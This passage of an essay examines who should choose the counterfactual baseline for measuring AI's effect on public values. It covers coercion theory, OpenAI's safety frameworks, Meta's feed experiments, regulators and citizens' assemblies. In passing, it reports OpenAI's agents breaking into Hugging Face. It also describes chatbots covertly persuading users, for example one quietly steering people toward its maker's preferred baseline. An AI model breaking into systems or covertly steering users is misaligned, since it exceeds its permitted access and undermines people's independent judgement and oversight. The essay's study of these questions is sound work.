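Dividing the credit so that it sums to 100 per cent requires an extra rule. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, split responsibility equally when a case needs both causes. For a patient who smoked and worked with asbestos, their method assigns 51.77 per cent to smoking, 45.57 per cent to asbestos and the remaining 2.66 per cent to neither. They chose the equal split for symmetry and fairness, and the data don't require it. For the robot tax, an equal split would give job losses and persuasion 5 points each. Online advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. A similar rule would give all 10 points to the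 chatbot if its argument came after the job losses.

### If all four baselines agreed

Suppose researchers found that AI had raised support for a policy by 9, 6, 4 and 2 points against the four baselines. People who disagreed about which baseline to use could still agree that AI had raised support by at least 2 points. But a fifth baseline, such as a world with AI only in hospitals, could give a different answer.

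Agreement among the four results would be weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because all four use the same measurement of actual values and share any error in it. In the DeepMind example, actual values are 0.54. If a faulty survey put them at 0.60, the four results would be +0.31, +0.18, +0.03 and +0.02. All four would be positive, although the last two should be negative. A mistaken assumption about how people respond to AI could also distort all four comparisons in the same way.

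Agreement also wouldn't show whether the change was good. Tomašev and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish a useful adaptation from a harmful one, such as a society gradually losing its respect for human rights. Assistants that slowed that loss would score negatively in the last two comparisons, although many people would welcome the delay.

AI may still have had an effect when the baselines disagree. A rule that held AI responsible only when all four baselines agreed would count a one-point shift from a deliberately slanted chatbot but ignore a twenty-point shift from mass unemployment caused by AI, because the no-persuasion baseline excludes the effects of unemployment.

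## Who gets to choose the baseline

If one researcher reports that AI has moved a public's values forward and another that it has held them back, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right relative to different baselines. If both are right, somebody has to decide which result should guide a law or a company's plans.

### Could the facts settle it?

Facts can rule out some baselines. A world in which nobody invented AI can't be used to study opinions about the pace of AI, because people there would have no such opinions. A world with a safer assistant is a poor standard for judging a company if nobody at the time knew how to build that assistant.

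More than one baseline usually passes these tests. In the earlier example of care for ageing parents, a historian who wants to know how AI has changed the country would compare the actual 50 per cent support for family care with the 55 per cent in a world without AI. A health ministry choosing between care robots and systems that coach relatives would compare the 50 per cent with the 65 per cent in the world that has coaching systems. Even if both had the same information, including what every adult in both imagined worlds believes, they would use different baselines because they have different purposes.

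Once people agree on a purpose, the facts may well determine the baseline. Disagreements about purposes are harder to resolve, especially when a person's interests depend on the answer.

People's ideas about what ought to happen affect what they call a cause, even in small everyday cases. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, though both regularly do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had. A pen would have been left if either of them had not taken one, so the difference in the answers came from the rule. Participants compared the morning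 with one on which everybody had followed it.

### What people expect and what they are owed

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this kind of choice explicit in "Coercion" (1969), where he set out to distinguish threats from offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they accept, so both need a baseline. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the two candidates the statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline, which is what morality requires.

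What normally happens and what morally ought to happen usually give the same verdict. People don't normally get shot for keeping their wallets, and shooting them for it would be wrong, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either standard. The two standards disagree in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person.

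Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would rather live in the world without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. This rule doesn't always pick the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money says that today the addict must beat somebody up to get them. Morally, the dealer should not supply the drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so by that baseline the new terms are a threat.

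The same two standards can lead to opposite judgments of AI. Suppose a social network has favoured angry posts for ten years, and its users have become less trusting. It then introduces a milder algorithm, and a year later 55 per cent of users say most people can be trusted. The figure would have been 50 per cent with the old algorithm. It would have been 65 per cent if the company had never favoured angry posts, and critics say it had a duty not to. The company can truthfully report that its new algorithm raised trust by 5 points, and the critics can truthfully reply that trust is 10 points lower than it would have been if the company had met that duty.

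| Baseline | Was it the expected course of events? | Was it the morally required one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI never invented | Hardly, since many groups were working towards AI | Only if inventing AI was wrong |
| AI ten years later | Possibly, for people who thought capable chatbots were decades away | If developers had a duty to wait |
| Other systems | Possibly, if small accidents decided which designs succeeded | If developers had a duty to build better ones |
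| No persuasive use | Hardly, since campaigns adopt almost every new medium | If such persuasion wrongs the people it targets |

The answers in the middle column depend on when someone forms the expectation. Someone asked in 1990 might have thought it quite likely that the public would have no capable chatbots in 2022, but someone who had used GPT-3 in 2020 would have thought it much less likely. The answers in the last column depend on disputed moral views. Also, if we measure a company's effect against what it ought to have done, the result already contains our judgement of the company, so we can't use it as evidence for that judgement. Kiener reports that critics see a similar risk of circularity in definitions of coercion that depend on whether a proposal is morally legitimate.

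Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, thought the expected course of events was too unstable to serve as a standard. A shopkeeper who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, but has only made them a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, calls Frankfurt's alternative the "subtraction baseline", because it removes the proposer's contribution and leaves everything else. This baseline resembles the inaction policy from the formal models of AI influence and has the same difficulty, since somebody has to say what would remain if a company's contribution to a society were removed.

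Nozick's way of breaking ties has the appeal of letting the public affected by AI choose the baseline, but people can prefer almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Michael Gorr's proposal to let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. It objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that warns it will cut off people who don't pay their bills would be making a coercive threat. People who dislike a change in values could prefer whichever baseline puts the most blame on AI, while people who welcome it could prefer one that gives AI the credit. AI may also have altered these preferences.

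Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion remains a standard work, based the comparison on people's rights instead. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That fits the historian and the health ministry, but two sides in a public argument may not agree on what is at issue.

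### How a baseline comes to look natural

People may choose a baseline without noticing. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the US Supreme Court did this in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. As Bernstein (2003) summarises the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the judges saw markets under the common law as part of nature rather than a legal construct, and measured other laws against them. Sunstein thought this was their main error, whereas critics usually accused them of interfering in politics.

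Two later cases about minimum wages show how a change of baseline can change who appears to be subsidizing whom. In 1923 the court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., reasoning that it forced employers to support people whose poverty was not their responsibility. This treats the wage a worker could get without the law as the neutral starting point, and anything above it as a payment taken from the employer. In 1937 the court upheld a similar law in Washington State. It reasoned that when wages are too low to live on, the community has to make up the difference, which amounts to "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". No new fact about wages had shown the first description to be false. The court had made a living wage the starting point, so an employer who paid less was now the one receiving help.

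Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history because the court of that period upheld many laws that departed from the common law. Sunstein accepted that his article was not legal history but maintained that the judges' use of common-law baselines mattered. The point about baselines would hold even if Sunstein had misread the judges' motives.

All four worlds without AI, or with different AI, can look natural in this way. "AI never invented" seems to show what people would value without technology's influence, but the public of 2021 had grown up with advertising, compulsory schooling and television. A ten-year delay can look like ordinary patience, though ten years is no more natural a choice than four. Among rival systems, whatever most companies sell tends to become the standard, and an assistant that waits for users to think first then looks like the unusual design that needs justifying.

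The baseline without persuasive uses of AI comes closest to what Sunstein criticised. It treats the loss of jobs to AI as background and a chatbot's argument as interference, much as the judges treated low wages as background and a minimum wage as interference. Yet companies decide to automate work, and governments write the tax and employment laws that make it profitable. Someone can still defend the distinction, perhaps because covert persuasion threatens democratic self-rule, but anyone who chooses the baseline for that reason has to state it.

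### Developers

The companies that build AI are best placed to know what their systems can do, because they can test a model before anyone else uses it and compare versions that outsiders will never see. They also have practice in choosing baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company watches for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

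For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Fixing the year matters because small gains can add up across models. Suppose 10 per cent of novices could complete a test task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises that figure by 4 percentage points. A company that compared each model only with the one before would report a 4-point gain each time, even though the fifth model would be 20 points above the 2021 baseline.

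Unlike the four baselines considered so far, this one freezes the tools of 2021 instead of asking how they would have developed without AI. Search engines and online courses would presumably have improved anyway, so the comparison may attribute some of that progress to AI. Overestimating AI's effect is cautious in a safety test, but freezing the baseline would be a mistake when measuring changes in values, because it would also leave out the effects of every later election, war and pandemic winter.

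OpenAI uses a different baseline year, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. AI meets the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. They already had AI tools by then, so the 2024 baseline leaves out any speedup those tools had already produced, which a 2021 baseline would count. In each case the company chose the standard for judging its own products, though both years may be sensible. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

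Before it tracks a risk in this way, OpenAI asks whether the harm would be "net new". A harm counts as net new if nobody could cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without access to frontier AI. The comparison covers the scale of the harm, who could cause it and how much it would cost. These details would matter for persuasion. A skilled canvasser can already change a voter's mind, but if a small group could use AI to hold ten million personal conversations in a week for a few thousand dollars, the scale and cost would be new.

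OpenAI nevertheless removed persuasion from the risks tracked in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will address such risks through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

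One of the criteria is that a harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A change in public values over twenty years would not be felt immediately. It might be impossible to remedy, because people who have adopted a new value may see nothing to remedy, like Alice after her assistant soothed away her worries about food. But the change would also have to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a shift in what people care about might do neither.

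The framework also has a clause on what OpenAI calls marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

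Suppose novices succeed at a test task 10 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 30 per cent with a rival's unprotected model, and 32 per cent with OpenAI's. OpenAI's model adds 22 percentage points to what people could do in 2021 but only 2 to what they can already do with the rival's. The 22-point gain still determines whether the model counts as highly capable, while the 2-point gain can affect how strong its safeguards need to be. The conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Without them, the same reasoning applied to public values would let each company say that its assistant makes people only slightly more dependent than its competitor's does.

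### A stated risk without a stated baseline

Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's published plans as "harmful manipulation". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies should assess. The code's definition covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and includes systems that significantly enhance someone's ability to persuade or deceive. It does not specify the baseline for measuring that enhancement, which could be a human campaign, an older model or no message at all. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the measured effect of AI ranged from about 5 to 13 points depending on which of these baselines was used.

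OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's public summary for the code. It keeps the tools of 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical threats. It defines three capability tiers for those threats, three for cyberattacks and three for loss of control over a model. It gives no tiers or baseline for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

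Monitoring can catch a coordinated influence campaign because its accounts and messages leave traces. It is less suited to measuring how much AI contributes to a gradual change in what millions of users think, and that measurement again requires a baseline.

OpenAI can also revise its standards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company said it would develop the Preparedness Framework further. Revision is reasonable when models change this fast. But the main objection to letting developers choose the baseline is that they gain from a flattering result, and being able to revise it after seeing the results makes that conflict of interest worse. Publishing results against both the old and new baselines would reduce the problem.

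### Whoever controls the data

A company can also change a baseline without formally choosing one. In 2020, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed and compared them with a baseline group that kept Facebook's ordinary algorithm. The experiment found no significant change in political attitudes. It ran from 24 September to 23 December, through the presidential election and the weeks of false claims about fraud that followed.

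Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the ordinary algorithm used for the control group's feed changed partway through the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, some of which pushed down news from untrustworthy sources.

Bagchi and colleagues measured the possible effect with a different dataset that Meta had given to researchers. They counted views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets over about a year and used an outside organisation's ratings to decide which were untrustworthy. The untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment, and rose again after Meta returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021.

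Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 units of such content, the algorithmic feed contained 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut that amount by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units. It would then have contained roughly 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less.

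The true correction is probably different, because the experiment began weeks before the election and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, which could affect their estimate. They also say that the exact dates and effects of most of the changes are not public, so an outsider cannot do the calculation properly.

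Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents, raised part of this objection when the study came out. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported her complaint that Meta already had some of its most aggressive election measures in place. She also argued that by then thousands of users had joined enormous groups that would fill a chronological feed with problematic posts. If she was right, Meta's earlier decisions had affected both sides of the comparison.

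The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the results to other periods. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stood by their overall conclusions and noted that the paper had warned that another ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

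The journal *Science* published an editorial to draw attention to the problem. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The agreement between Meta and the academics was meant to protect the research from interference. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote. These rules protected the findings, but Meta still controlled the algorithm that served as the baseline.

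The argument over such partnerships has continued. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* treats the emergency changes as one sign that industry control undermines this research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who both worked on the Meta studies, reject the accusation that researchers let companies control how they coded their variables. They agree, however, that companies have too much power over access to data.

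The best argument for letting data holders choose the baseline is that nobody else can run the comparison. Even the critics had to use data from Meta, which, as of 2024, had not updated that collection since 2022. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows what researchers are about to measure could adjust its algorithm to look better. They don't show that Meta did this, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud. Requiring a platform to freeze its algorithm during a study could be dangerous in a crisis. Requiring it to record and disclose every major change would be less restrictive and would let researchers identify which algorithm served as their baseline.

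### Regulators

Governments have long compared the real world with an imagined one. In the United States, the main guidance for federal agencies, Circular A-4, tells them to measure a rule's costs and benefits against a forecast of the world without it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the circular in 2003. President Biden's administration replaced it in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. The versions differ sharply over how much weight to give benefits in the distant future, but both use this baseline.

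The 2003 circular doesn't let agencies assume that nothing would change without a new rule. They should consider how markets will develop, what other rules are coming and how far people will obey the existing ones. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, agencies should consider using more than one. They should compare all the options for a rule against the same baseline, so that an agency can't make its favourite option look better by judging it against a more pessimistic forecast than the others.

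The circular's example concerns the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. When the Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules in 1998, it used one baseline in which people followed the 1979 rules exactly and another that reflected how the agency had actually been applying them. Years of lenient practice had already made the programme much cheaper, so the two baselines gave very different estimates of the savings. A regulator of AI would face a similar choice if a law banned covert persuasion but nobody enforced it.

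Regulators have a stronger claim than companies to choose on the public's behalf. They answer to elected governments, usually have to publish their reasoning, and can hold every company to the same standard. But a baseline designed for judging new rules is the wrong one for judging what AI has already done. Suppose AI has raised support for a basic income from 30 to 46 per cent, and a proposed limit on chatbots would lower it to 43. Under Circular A-4, the limit's effect would be the 3-point drop from 46. The 16-point rise AI has already caused is part of the forecast used as the baseline, so it is treated as normal, much like market wages in Sunstein's account.

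The circular's history also shows how vulnerable such guidance is to politics. A new president changed the official method with one order. If an agency published a yearly estimate of AI-caused value change, a government close to the AI industry could switch the baseline from "AI never invented" to "other systems", and the reported effect might fall immediately.

### A public chosen by lot

The people whose values are being studied have an obvious claim to choose the baseline. The choice depends largely on what the comparison is for, and citizens are as entitled as engineers to say whether it matters more to know AI's total effect or the effect of one company's design. However, few people would want to study counterfactuals, and a quick poll would mostly record first impressions.

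Citizens' assemblies offer a way round this. Organisers select a group at random, usually adjust it to match the population in age, sex and region, and give it time to hear evidence and deliberate. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members of the public and a judge as chair. It recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66.4 per cent of voters voted to remove it. That result is some evidence that a small group can deliberate on a bitterly contested moral question and reach a conclusion the wider public will accept. An assembly on baselines could hear the historian and the health ministry explain what each wanted to know.

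But an assembly depends on whoever writes its task. In 2019 France convened 150 people selected by lot and asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990. The government had already chosen the comparison year, which affects how deep the cut must be. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 80 in 2019. A 40 per cent cut from the 1990 level leaves 60 units, only a quarter below the 2019 level, while the same percentage cut from the 2019 level leaves 48. Whoever writes the instructions for an assembly on AI could likewise choose the baseline in advance, for instance by asking "how far has this chatbot changed our values compared with its competitors?"

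Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members rewrite the question and call their own experts, but another objection would remain even if they did everything right.

### The circularity argument

The members of an assembly have lived with AI for years, like everyone else. They may have asked a chatbot to explain the briefing papers. One can set out the worry as an argument:

1. The public has the authority to choose the baseline because the choice should reflect what the public values.
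2. AI has already helped to shape what the public values.
3. The purpose of the baseline is to test AI's influence on those values.
4. A choice can't certify a test as sound if the influence under test helped to produce the choice.
5. So the public's choice can't certify the baseline.

Suppose that years of using helpful assistants have led people to see AI as something like electricity, and to think it silly to imagine a world without it. They would then reject "AI never invented" as a baseline and choose "other systems", which hides any effect that all assistants share. Their fondness for AI would have led them to choose a baseline that makes AI look harmless.

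The natural repair is to ask what people would have chosen without AI's influence. But that is another counterfactual, and it needs a baseline of its own. For any world w, let f(w) be the baseline that its people would choose. We could call a baseline b self-supporting if

f(b) = b,

which means that the people living in that world would choose it too.

It may be that no baseline passes this test. If our public would choose "no persuasive use", people in that world would choose "other systems", and people with other systems would choose "no persuasive use", then checking each choice against the next would go back and forth forever. It may also be that more than one baseline passes. If people in the delayed world would choose delay and people with other systems would choose other systems, we would still have to decide between the two. In the world where nobody invented AI, people could hardly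 choose at all, since they would not know the alternatives.

### Influence and disqualification

The fourth premise is the weakest. Taken strictly, it would also stop people who went to school from judging schools and newspaper readers from judging the press. All adults owe many of their values to influences they did not choose, and we still let them vote on education and media law. We have reason to distrust a judgement when an influence would have pushed people towards it whether or not the judgement was good. We therefore have more reason to distrust a person's choice of baseline if their chatbot has quietly favoured the one that suits its maker than if they learned about baselines from an accurate chatbot.

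Organisers could test for the second kind of influence by, for example, recruiting 600 people, giving half of them only printed papers and human advisers, and letting the others prepare with a popular assistant. If both halves chose the same baselines for similar reasons, the assistant probably didn't steer its users during preparation. The experiment couldn't remove the effects of earlier years, but it would make part of a philosophical objection measurable.

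The second premise may also be weaker than it sounds, because AI could have shaped some of a public's values without shaping the ones that bear on choosing a baseline. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income moved opinion by about 1 point. Few chatbot conversations touch on economic policy, and presumably fewer touch on counterfactuals. But a general trust in AI could affect the choice without any conversation about baselines, and nobody has measured whether it does.

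One can question the first premise as well. Perhaps the public has authority because its members have to live with the decision and no one else has a better right to make it, not because its values are good. An electorate can authorise a government without certifying that it chose the best one. On this view, the public can legitimately choose a baseline even if the argument is sound, because its conclusion concerns only certification. Critics could then accept the public's right to decide and still try to persuade it that it has chosen badly.

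### Choosing early

Another reply is to choose the baseline soon and record the date, before future systems can influence the choice. Medical researchers do something similar when they register their analysis plan for a trial before seeing the results. If an assembly chose a baseline in 2027, an assistant released in 2035 could not have affected the choice.

A baseline can be older than the decision to use it. The 2021 tools in OpenAI's baseline predate ChatGPT, but the version of the framework described here is from 2025, when the company already had several popular products to judge. Similarly, if today's public chose a 1956 baseline, they would still be choosing under the influence of AI.

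Choosing early has a drawback too, because people in 2045 may have good reasons to care about effects that nobody thought of in 2027, and it is not obvious why the earlier public's choice should bind them. The conflict resembles the one between Alice's earlier wish to eat well and her later contentment. A compromise would be to let later assemblies add baselines but not drop the old ones. Statistical offices often do something like this when they change how they calculate a price index. They publish both series for a while so that users can see how much of a change comes from the method. If AI had gradually made the public more forgiving towards AI, comparing the old and new results might reveal it.

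### Reporting several baselines

Circular A-4 advises considering alternative baselines, which suggests a third option. If researchers report results for all four worlds, no one has to certify one as correct, and readers can use the result that fits their purpose. People with opposed interests could also each nominate a baseline, which would make it harder for a company to fill the list with near copies of its own product.

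Somebody still has to decide which results to report and which to put first. Choosing is also a problem whenever a decision needs one number. Suppose a law requires an independent inquiry when AI has changed a public value by more than 5 points, and the four results are 9, 6, 4 and 2. Two results exceed the limit and two do not. Lawmakers could require an inquiry if any result exceeds the limit, or only if they all do, but then the highest or lowest result alone would determine the outcome. Reporting several results would at least show everyone that the outcome depended on the choice of baseline.

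### A comparison with democratic borders

Political theorists call a similar puzzle the boundary problem. A democracy lets the people decide, but they can't vote on who counts as "the people" without first knowing who may vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examined the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on the decision, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the principle makes sense only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions could mean nearly everybody in the world.

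Choosing a baseline raises the same problem about membership. The people most directly concerned by a comparison between two chatbots are their users, but a comparison with a world without AI also concerns translators who lost their work and patients who got a new drug, even if they have never used a chatbot. So we can't identify the people concerned before choosing the baseline, and Goodin's reasoning favours a wide membership. An assembly from one country would be a doubtful judge of a product used in a hundred others. OpenAI's survey was broader, covering 19 countries, but about 1,000 participants is a small number for so many places, and the company set the questions.

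The two problems differ in how much harm a bad start does. People outside a democracy's borders cannot vote against their exclusion. A public that AI has influenced can still hear criticism, compare results and change its mind, unless that influence has made it unwilling to. Most democracies began with borders and voting rules that no fair vote had approved, and many later extended the vote to people originally excluded. A first assembly on baselines could be provisional in the same way, with a fixed date for a second assembly that could add to the first one's list.
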